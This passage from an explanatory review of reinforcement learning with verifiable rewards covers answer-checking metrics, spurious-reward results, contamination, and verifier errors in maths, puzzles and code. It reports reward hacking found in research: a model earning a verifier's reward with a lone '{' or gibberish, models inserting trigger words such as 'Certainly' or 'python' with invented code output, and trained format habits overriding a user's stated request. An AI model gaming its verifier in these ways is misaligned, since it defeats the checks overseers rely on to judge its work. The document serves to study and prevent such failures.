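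Because a model with enough attempts may guess a right answer, Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. If a model gives G responses to a problem and D of them are correct in both respects, the estimate for that problem is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Ordinary pass@K uses the same formula with the number of right answers in place of D. Suppose 4 of 8 responses have the right answer, but only one of them reasons correctly. Then pass@2 is 1 − 6/28, or 79%, while CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 21/28, or 25%.

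Wen and colleagues judged the reasoning by running another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, several times on each response. They reported results under three rules, accepting the reasoning if any check passed, if most did, or only if all did. They also read some of the cases where the two measures disagreed.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the base model caught up on ordinary pass@K as the number of attempts grew, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was smaller on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could reach soundly reasoned answers given enough attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

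When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, correct reasoning became more common among right answers to the training problems. But after 400 steps, when nearly every answer to most of these problems was right, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of right answers on the median problem. When every answer in a group is right, every advantage is zero, so the reward does not discourage the reasoning the judge rejected in the other 30%.

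All these results depend on the judge. As Wen and colleagues point out, another interpretation is that the model learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no errors. In a separate test that relied less on the judge, they fine-tuned the base model on responses collected at different stages of the training. Responses from later stages produced better models, and those from the end of training nearly reproduced the single-attempt accuracy of DAPO-Qwen-32B. This was true even of responses in which the judge had found mistakes, so either their reasoning had improved in other ways or many of the mistakes didn't matter much.

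### Right answers that come from nowhere

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a reward for matching the reference answer. Four annotators then examined solutions that reached the right answer by unsound reasoning, and the team sorted the flaws into six types.

| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
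|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | "Simplifies" 16/64 to 1/4 by deleting both sixes | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares the rule true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle Step | After some confused working, writes the correct x = 1003 without justification | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
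| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

These flaws aren't equally serious. A model that doesn't check whether x is 0 may otherwise be following the intended procedure, whereas a Miracle Step replaces the procedure. In one example, the problem asks for every pair of functions that satisfies a certain equation. The model tries two pairs, which fail, and then writes down the correct pair with no derivation. It checks this pair only for n = 1 and gives it as the only solution. It doesn't prove that there are no others, which is the hard part of such a problem.

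To measure the problem on a larger scale, Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, which agreed well with their human experts. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the trained model's verified score, which requires sound reasoning, was only 26.7%, about 31 points below its ordinary score.

They also tested stronger models from 2025 on 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly only by flawed reasoning. The judge found unsound reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary problems, because the problems were chosen for being prone to flawed solutions.

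Mang and colleagues' results are compatible with Wen and colleagues', because sound reasoning can become more common during training while many unsound solutions remain. The taxonomy comes from a model that had already been trained, so it doesn't show whether the reward created Miracle Steps or just failed to remove them. A reward that also graded the working made them much rarer, so they aren't inevitable.

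### Is the model remembering the answer?

A model may be able to guess a correct answer without deriving it. Mang and colleagues made the model answer with no working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

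The figure was 83% for problems with Miracle Steps and 63% for those with other types of flaw. Mang and colleagues think memorisation probably contributes. The problems were too hard for the model to solve easily, and their answers were too varied to guess at random. Mang and colleagues add that the link is only a correlation, and it may be based on few cases, since the taxonomy contains just 21 Miracle Steps.

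One of their examples looks more like educated guessing than memory. The problem is to count the whole numbers up to 2024 that have a certain property, and the answer is 809, which is two fifths of 2024, rounded down. The model's most likely answers included 1012, 506 and 1518, which are a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2024, as well as 807, 808 and 810. Having memorised 809 would do little to explain why the model favoured those other numbers, but guessing simple fractions of 2024 would produce a list much like this one.

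Either way, the model is taking a shortcut, though educated guessing may continue to work on similar problems where remembering fails.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Both sides so far have assumed that the reward caused the model's improvement. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with much worse rewards in place of the correct one. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

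| Reward | What earned it | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer, taken from the majority vote | 24.1 |
| Random | Nothing; each response had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, yet they raised scores almost three quarters as much as correct rewards did. A higher score after RLVR therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the rewards.

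The effect depended heavily on the model. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. The OLMo2 models improved substantially only with informative rewards, and the Llama models gained little or got worse with the spurious ones. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models. The other rewards changed the score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

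Shao and colleagues then looked at how the model's solutions had changed. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions. It couldn't run the code, so it wrote out a predicted output. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for those without it. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of solutions contained code. Making the model begin with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

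With correct rewards, the model used more code at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words. Correct and random rewards produced broadly similar gains on MATH-500, so the scores don't show that they pushed the model towards different procedures.

### How a coin toss can change a model

When rewards are random, every step has a task-advantage ratio of 1, so Barzilai and colleagues' theorem predicts no change on average. However, their analysis leaves out clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far a single round of updates can move each token's probability. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping in the February 2026 revision of their paper.

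Suppose the limit is 20%. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, rewards can no longer raise it but penalties can still lower it, so the upper limit has a net downward effect. The lower limit does the reverse, because after a fall of more than 20% only rewards can still change the probability. For a token that started at 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and the two effects roughly cancel. A token that started at 85% cannot reach its upper limit of 102%, so only the upward effect remains. Over many random updates, the model does more of whatever it already did most, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code.

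When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, code use and accuracy no longer rose steadily. Some runs still improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this mechanism. They calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a useful training signal. In their account, clipping makes a model's responses less varied, but that alone doesn't make them more accurate. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that a stronger model produces fewer wrong responses for the random reward to reinforce, so the training does less damage. This seems a better explanation of why strong models aren't harmed than of a 21-point gain.

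### Had the models already seen the problems?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give a simpler explanation, that Qwen2.5 had already seen the test problems. They showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, despite not having the whole question. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the Qwen models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems word for word and answered only 2% correctly.

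This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen2.5's training data. If so, training with any reward that makes the model more confident could help it retrieve solutions it had memorised. Its score would then rise, though it would be no better at solving new problems.

To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations, with up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five-step and ten-step problems. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers caused a rapid collapse.

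The comparison wasn't quite fair to the random reward. The answers were long decimals that the model almost never matched exactly, so the "correct" reward gave partial credit:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the right one. (The original adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) If the right answer is 8,586 and the model gives 8,590, the reward is still almost 0.5. This reward contains far more information than a match-or-nothing reward, but it gives credit for good approximations. The experiment shows that an informative reward helps on new problems, but it doesn't show that the model learned to calculate exactly.

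Wu and colleagues found another reason to distrust the gains on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much worse when its prompts used the standard chat format, which it hadn't been trained on. Much of its apparent improvement came from getting used to the format, which brought its score back to what it had already been without the format.

Contamination is probably only part of the explanation, though. Shao and colleagues report that the model remained accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which memorised answers can't explain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found large gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. It used saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its original training, including mid-training, a late stage with more carefully chosen and task-focused data.

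In one experiment, they trained two of these copies on the same responses with the same random rewards. One copy came from just before mid-training and the other from shortly after it began.

| Source of the responses | Copy being trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
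| Later copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for the difference between the copies, because both trained on the same number of wrong responses. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later copy already had skills that it wasn't yet using reliably. In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never went above 23%.

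The best runs are far above the averages, but identifying them requires the right answers, so random rewards aren't a dependable way to train a model. Still, the results make it hard to argue that contamination explains every gain. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies they reviewed used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

These disputes are about why the score rises, but in each explanation the model is doing something it could already do before the training, whether that is retrieving a memorised solution, writing more code or showing its working. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running spurious rewards as a control to see how much of a gain depends on correct answers.

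### New abilities, or old ones more often?

Correct rewards might also only bring out abilities a model already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. They used up to 1,024 attempts or more per problem. RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

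An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Chance of solving problem A per attempt | Chance of solving problem B per attempt | pass@1 | pass@500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training makes the model much more reliable on some problems, but the model loses its rare successes on others. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

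The losses can be small. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that, with 4,096 attempts at each of 272 Minerva problems, 175 were solvable both before and after training, 89 were solvable at neither point, 3 became solvable and 5 stopped being solvable.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing reasoning more frequent without adding new reasoning. As further evidence, they measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's responses to only two AIME problems, and found that they resembled responses the base model was already likely to write. In contrast, they found that a distilled model, which learns from a stronger model's solutions, stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts both had.

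Wen and colleagues reply that base models get much of their pass@k by guessing, which is why the trained model kept its lead on CoT-Pass@K. But Yue and colleagues had also checked for guessing, by reading the base model's solutions to hard problems that it rarely got right. They found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of 25 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and for 5 of 6 from AIME 2024 (they left out a seventh as ambiguous). Six problems are too few to settle much, but they are a reason not to dismiss the base model's successes as luck. Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions but used a less reliable judge.

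Programming should give clearer evidence, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck, but the results conflict. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in code as in mathematics. Wen and colleagues tested different models and found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat the model it was trained from on most versions of the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark, even when the models had many attempts. In a similar comparison, the lead came from medium and hard problems. Different training recipes may explain the disagreement.

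RLVR has also clearly taken some models beyond the base model's observed abilities. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, for example, some problem families went from no successes to mastery. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a well-ordered series of problems can extend a model beyond its base. The claim that RLVR can't add abilities therefore looks too strong as a general rule, though it may describe many ordinary training runs.

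Even if we knew whether training raises pass@k, we still wouldn't know whether it teaches the intended procedure. A base model might derive an answer properly once in 500 attempts, and nine times in ten after training. In Yue and colleagues' terms, the model would have gained no new ability, but the reward would have taught it to use the intended procedure. Another trained model might solve a problem its base model never solved, but do so by jumping to the answer. Its pass@k would have risen even though it hadn't learned to derive the answer.

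## Tasks with more than one right answer

Most of the mathematics problems above have a single right answer, but planning and search problems often have several equally good ones. If a dataset stores only one of them, an exact comparison rejects the others. Alam and Rastogi avoided this by keeping only problems with one best solution. Developers who keep problems with several best solutions have to decide what the verifier should compare.

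### How a reward can teach a tie-breaking rule

Suppose a model has to put three tasks in order, and A and B must both come before C. The orders A, B, C and B, A, C are equally valid. The program that produced the dataset's answers always picks the alphabetically first available task, so the canonical answer is A, B, C. Four rollouts all solve the problem, two with each order.

| Rollouts | Valid? | Reward | Advantage |
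|---|---|---|---|
| Two with A, B, C | yes | 1 | +1 |
| Two with B, A, C | yes | 0 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The update makes the model less likely to start with B, although nothing in the problem favours A. Over many such problems, the model learns the reference solver's tie-breaking rule.

The model can still learn the algorithm as well. Suppose the four rollouts are instead A, B, C; B, A, C; C, A, B; and C, B, A. Only the first earns the reward, so its advantage is about +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The valid order B, A, C receives the same penalty as the two invalid ones. But the two rollouts that put C last have an average advantage of +0.58, and the two that put it first average −0.58, so on balance the update makes the model more likely to put C last. Once the model stops producing invalid orders, it has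 only the tie-breaking rule left to learn.

An arbitrary preference for A may do no harm, but exact matching can also rank a shortcut above a correct algorithm, which is more serious. On this problem, a model that sorts the letters and ignores the constraints earns a reward of 1, while a model that follows the constraints but happens to start with B earns 0.

If the solver broke ties at random, there would be no tie-breaking rule to learn, and no model could average more than 0.5 on new problems with two valid orders. Random tie-breaking is more useful in supervised learning, where the target can be a distribution of solutions. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* (2024) ran classical algorithms several times with random tie-breaking and trained networks to predict the resulting distribution. One prediction could then yield several different solutions.

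### How quickly the valid orders multiply

A fourth task with no constraints can go in any of four places in either valid order, which makes eight valid orders. With n tasks and the same two constraints on C, there are n!/3 valid orders, because C comes after both A and B in a third of all orders. The last column below assumes a model that always gives a valid order, chosen at random.

| Tasks | Valid orders | Chance that at least one of eight rollouts matches the canonical order |
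|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 8 | 66% |
| 5 | 40 | 18% |
| 6 | 240 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 1,209,600 | 0.0007% |

With six tasks, this flawless model would get no reward in about 97% of its groups, so it would learn nothing from them. Real models don't choose at random. A model that tends to keep tasks in the order of the prompt will match far more often if the reference solver does the same, so the reward depends partly on whether their ordering tendencies match.

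### Three ways to check an answer

| Check | What it needs | Correct answers it rejects | Shortcuts it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match to one solution | One stored solution | Every other valid solution | Copying the solver's habits |
| Test of the required property | Code for every rule of the task, and the best possible value if the solution must be optimal | None, if the code is right | Anything a missing rule lets through; trial and error |
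| Comparison of the value only | One stored number | None, because all optimal solutions have the same value | Guessing; reporting the right number for an invalid solution |

For the ordering problem, a property test has to check that every task appears exactly once and that A and B come before C. If the programmer forgets the first condition, an empty list passes, because it breaks no rule about order.

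Testing whether a solution is valid is often easy, but testing whether it's optimal can be much harder. A program can check a route through a maze by following it step by step. To check that no shorter route exists, it also needs the length of the shortest route, so somebody has to solve the maze first.

Some tasks can be graded without a solver. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, built 400 training environments, several of which rely on the fact that checking an answer can take much less computation than finding one. Their Sudoku environment fills in a complete grid, hides some of the cells and tests the model's answer against the rules of Sudoku, so any valid solution earns the reward. Another environment differentiates a function, gives the model the result and asks for a function with that derivative. This task also has many right answers, since x² and x² + 7 both have the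 derivative 2x. For sorting a list of numbers, where only one output is right, Zeng and colleagues compare the model's answer with the output of a sorting program, and exact matching rejects no correct answers.

Accepting every valid solution also makes it easier to succeed by trial and error. Pang and Wang's model, for example, often listed candidate inputs instead of deriving one.

Comparing only the value takes little computation and treats tied solutions equally, but it discards most of the evidence, as Alam and Rastogi's answer-only reward did for scheduling. A small whole number is also easy to guess. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) makes large solution spaces a design principle for its tasks, partly to reduce reward hacking.

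### Scorers in practice

Reasoning Gym is an open library of more than 100 puzzle generators for RLVR. According to its documentation, some tasks have one correct answer, while others, such as Rubik's Cube, have many. Each dataset therefore has its own scoring function, which receives the model's answer and the full problem record, so it can test the answer against the puzzle's rules instead of comparing it with the stored solution.

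The examples in Stojanovski and colleagues' paper show why a single rule wouldn't suit every task. One task, writing out a grid of numbers in spiral order, has only one right answer. Another is a four-by-four Sudoku with four numbers filled in. That puzzle has one solution but would have six without the 3 in its third row.

A third task asks for the shortest path through a grid, and the stored answer is "up right right". No other path in that grid is as short, but if the blocked cell to the right of the start were open, "right up right" and "right right up" would be equally good. The prompt is also ambiguous. It asks for a sequence of directions, but its last sentence asks for the length of the shortest path, so a model could reasonably answer "3".

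Even a good property test fails if the program can't find the answer. Oumi, a library for training language models, scores Countdown by evaluating the model's equation, so it accepts both 3 × 5 + 7 and 7 + 5 × 3 for a target of 22. But its code looks for the equation only on the last line of the response. If the model adds a closing remark on a new line, the scorer treats the response as having no answer. For school mathematics problems, the strict mode of Oumi's scorer looks for a number directly after four hash signs and a space, so it misses the number if a dollar sign comes before it.

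NVIDIA's developer guide *equivalence match* recommends extracting an answer and comparing it with the reference in separate steps. Developers can then tell a response with no readable answer from one with a wrong answer.

### How often rule-based verifiers reject right mathematics

A mathematics problem may have only one right answer but many ways to write it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem whose reference answer is π/4. The model answered 45°, which is the same angle, but a rule-based verifier marked it wrong.

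They tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They used GPT-4o to label which answers were correct, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators. The table gives the share of correct answers that each verifier rejected. The first four datasets contain mathematics problems, and the last covers science and other subjects.

| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
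|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| veRL | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

At least 98% of the answers the verifiers accepted were right. The paper's headline figure, that rule-based verifiers reject 14% of correct answers, matches the mathematics average for only one of them, veRL's, which mostly compares strings. The other two can interpret mathematical notation, and they rejected 7% to 8% of correct answers.

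Rejections were more common for stronger models. Huang and colleagues think this is because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers take more complicated forms. If so, the same verifier will get worse as the models it trains improve.

The 38.5% in *TinyV* is a share of rejected answers, but a rough calculation makes the two studies comparable. *TinyV* collected four responses to each of about 250,000 problems, or around a million in total. The verifier rejected 226,000 of these responses, of which 87,000 were correct. If nearly all of the rest were accepted and correct, the verifier rejected about 10% of the correct answers.

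The most common cause was ordinary language in one of the two answers, such as "odd" where the stored answer was "any odd number of participants". Differences in formatting and notation came next. Some answers listed the same items in a different order, which is the same problem as with tasks A, B and C. In one case, the model gave the same four pairs of numbers as the stored answer, but in a different one of the 24 possible orders.

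What counts as correct is partly a matter of choice here too. TinyV treats 85.71 as correct when the reference answer is 600/7, although the two numbers aren't equal. Under a stricter standard, fewer of the rejected answers would count as correct.

### What a model-based verifier gains and loses

A language model can recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle without a special rule. Huang and colleagues used a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to recheck only the answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected. On the four mathematics datasets, this lowered the share of correct answers rejected from about 7% to about 4%, but raised the share of accepted answers that were wrong from about 0.5% to 2%.

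Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the combined verifier, compared with 55.0% when trained with rules alone. Training with the combined verifier took about 26% longer.

*TinyV* follows the same plan with a small model that gives a verdict without reasoning first, which added only 6% to the computation. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 58.6% to 68.7% on problems chosen because their answers are hard to check. On three standard benchmarks, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.0, so most of the benefit was on the kind of answer that the rules had been rejecting.

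The main weakness of a model-based verifier is that it can accept nonsense as correct. Huang and colleagues gave verifiers 471 problems with deliberately bad answers. Some were only a symbol such as "{", and others began with a sentence claiming that the answer was correct.

| Verifier | Accepted a bare symbol | Accepted a reassuring opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6% | 21.7% |
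| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | 29.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Fine-tuning made the DeepSeek model better at judging ordinary answers but easier to exploit. When Huang and colleagues used the fine-tuned version to judge answers during training, the model being trained eventually learned to earn the reward with a single "{" or a stretch of gibberish. This didn't happen with the original version, even though it had accepted a bare symbol almost as often in the tests. Huang and colleagues suspect the model they were training was too weak to find the exploit, in which case a stronger one might succeed.

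They recommend verifiers such as xVerify, which give a verdict without writing out reasoning that a misleading answer could steer. When they trained with xVerify-3B, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgements. This is encouraging, but their comparison included only two verifiers of this kind, both xVerify models, whose robustness may also come from how their developers trained them.

### When the learned format overrides the request

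A verifier that accepts answers in only one format also rewards the model for using that format. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, measured how much of an apparent improvement can come from this. They scored Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K word problems before and after training. With a scorer that required the answer to follow four hash signs, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 91.6%. With a lenient scorer, which used the last number in the response if it found no hash signs, accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

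Chang and colleagues then tested whether the habit could override an instruction. They trained the same model to put its answers in a box, but asked it at test time to put them after hash signs. Before training, it complied with this request in 95% of its responses. They ran the training five times with different random seeds. In four runs, compliance fell to between 21% and 60%, and nearly all the responses that ignored the request used a box instead. In the fifth, compliance rose to 98%. The same four runs got worse when the request was worded in two other ways.

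The conflict went in only one direction, because models trained to use hash signs still used a box almost every time the prompt asked for one. The original model may have had a stronger preference for boxes, which training then reinforced. But this kind of preference is easy to change. In a separate supervised learning experiment, Chang and colleagues reversed the model's preferred format by changing only the marker around the final answer in the example solutions.

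## How accepted errors spread during training

Even if a verifier wrongly accepts only one response in a hundred at first, training can spread the error to almost every response. Every update makes rewarded responses more likely, including those rewarded by mistake. If the mistakenly rewarded responses share a feature, such as a symbol or a stock phrase, the model can learn to produce it.

Egashira and colleagues studied this by corrupting a correct verifier in chosen ways. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to work out decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, a task from Reasoning Gym. Training ran for 500 steps, each with 64 new sums and four rollouts per sum. The researchers tracked the oracle reward throughout.

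### Random and systematic errors

A verifier's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is right, as when it has a 50% chance of accepting any wrong answer. They are systematic if the probability also depends on some other property of the problem or the response, such as a keyword or the distance from the right answer. The rate of random errors stays the same during training, but the rate of systematic errors can change as the model learns to trigger or avoid them.

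The table gives the share of new sums that each model got right in a single attempt.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers if the response uses a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
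| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and rejected correct answers mostly just delayed learning. When the verifier rejected answers that used a common formatting mark, the models stopped using it and then learned almost as well as before. The main exception was OLMo, which finished 13.5 points behind when the verifier randomly rejected half of its correct answers. The experiment doesn't show whether more training would have closed that gap.

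Accepting near-misses did more harm. The right answer to the sum above is 79.637, so a verifier with a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. By about step 50, almost every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so nearly every rollout was rewarded and the models had almost nothing left to learn from. Egashira and colleagues call this a plateau, meaning that the oracle reward rises but stops well short of what training with a correct verifier would have achieved.

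"Certainly" also caused a plateau, but "python" caused a collapse, leaving both models far worse than before training. The pattern was the same in three repetitions with different random seeds and in a larger model, OLMo3-32B.

### Why one keyword was so much worse than the other

When the keyword was "Certainly", both models opened with "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. When it was "python", they wrote Python code, which they couldn't run, and made up its output, instead of just adding the word to their usual response. One such response gave about −33.05 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. Both kinds of response earned the full reward.

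Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger. They take the responses that contain the trigger, work out the advantage each would have had under a correct verifier, and average the results:

C(t) = (sum of A*_i over the responses containing t) / (number of those responses)

Suppose two of four rollouts are right, so a correct verifier would give those two an advantage of +1 and the other two −1. If the trigger appears in both right rollouts and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. If it appears in one right rollout and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is about −0.33. A positive value means that rollouts with the trigger tend to be better than average at the real task.

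To test the idea, they trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. These four runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Oracle reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
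| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage became common because they occur naturally in good solutions. The model kept adding correctly, but it stopped improving because it earned the reward whether or not its answer was right.

The other two phrases have almost the same negative conditional advantage but led to very different outcomes. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" appeared less than half as often as "reason step by" at the start, and the model learned to add correctly without it. Every response containing "let me verify" earned the reward, so the verifier never penalised the phrase. Correct responses without it were more common and probably came to dominate first.

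The word "python" fits this account less well. Egashira and colleagues report that training can collapse completely even when the verifier accepts very few wrong answers at the start. They also found a less consistent trend for single words than for three-word phrases, which are tied more closely to a specific behaviour. So conditional advantage and starting frequency explain much of the difference between triggers, but they don't reliably predict how a training run will turn out.

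### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near-misses that a verifier accepted by allowing only overestimates or only underestimates. The narrower verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse than with the wider range, especially for OLMo. They suggest that accepted errors on both sides pull the model in opposite directions, while errors on one side push it steadily away from the right answer.

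At the other extreme, one experiment used a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English. It rejected almost all correct answers at first, but this only delayed learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words, which somehow led the language-detection software to misclassify its responses.

The same flaw can also affect models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so a verifier that rewarded the word did not harm it. When Egashira and colleagues combined the ban on English with a reward for "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese and therefore rarely produced the English keyword. OLMo's training collapsed completely under the same verifier.

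The trigger's reliability also affected training. When "python" earned the reward for only 80% of wrong answers, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the keyword, and training was nearly normal. One likely reason is that a correct sum always earns the reward. Once a model can add correctly more than half the time, doing the arithmetic earns more reward on average than using a keyword that works half the time, though it can never earn more than a keyword that always works.

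Accepted errors tied to a single problem, like those Zhang studied in programming, may not spread at all. Gupta and Joshi conclude more generally that an error's structure matters more than its rate. This is well supported for small models on mathematics and code, where they gathered most of their evidence.

### Why random noise does less harm

Earlier studies had found that RLVR can still work when many of the rewards are wrong. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed 40% of the rewards in mathematics training, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved rapidly. Gupta and Joshi report that its MATH-500 score rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed.

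Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain this tolerance with a quantity called Youden's index:

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

With 40% of rewards reversed, the verifier accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so right answers still earn 0.2 more reward on average (J = 0.2). In Rad and colleagues' idealised model, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect verifier, and more noise only slows training. If J is zero, accuracy doesn't improve, and if J is negative, it falls. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted.

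However, their theory assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. The "python" verifier breaks this assumption because it rewards some wrong answers more often than others, and the model can learn to write the ones it rewards more often. This verifier accepts every right answer, so J can't fall below zero, and the worst the theory can predict is no learning. But Qwen's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6%.

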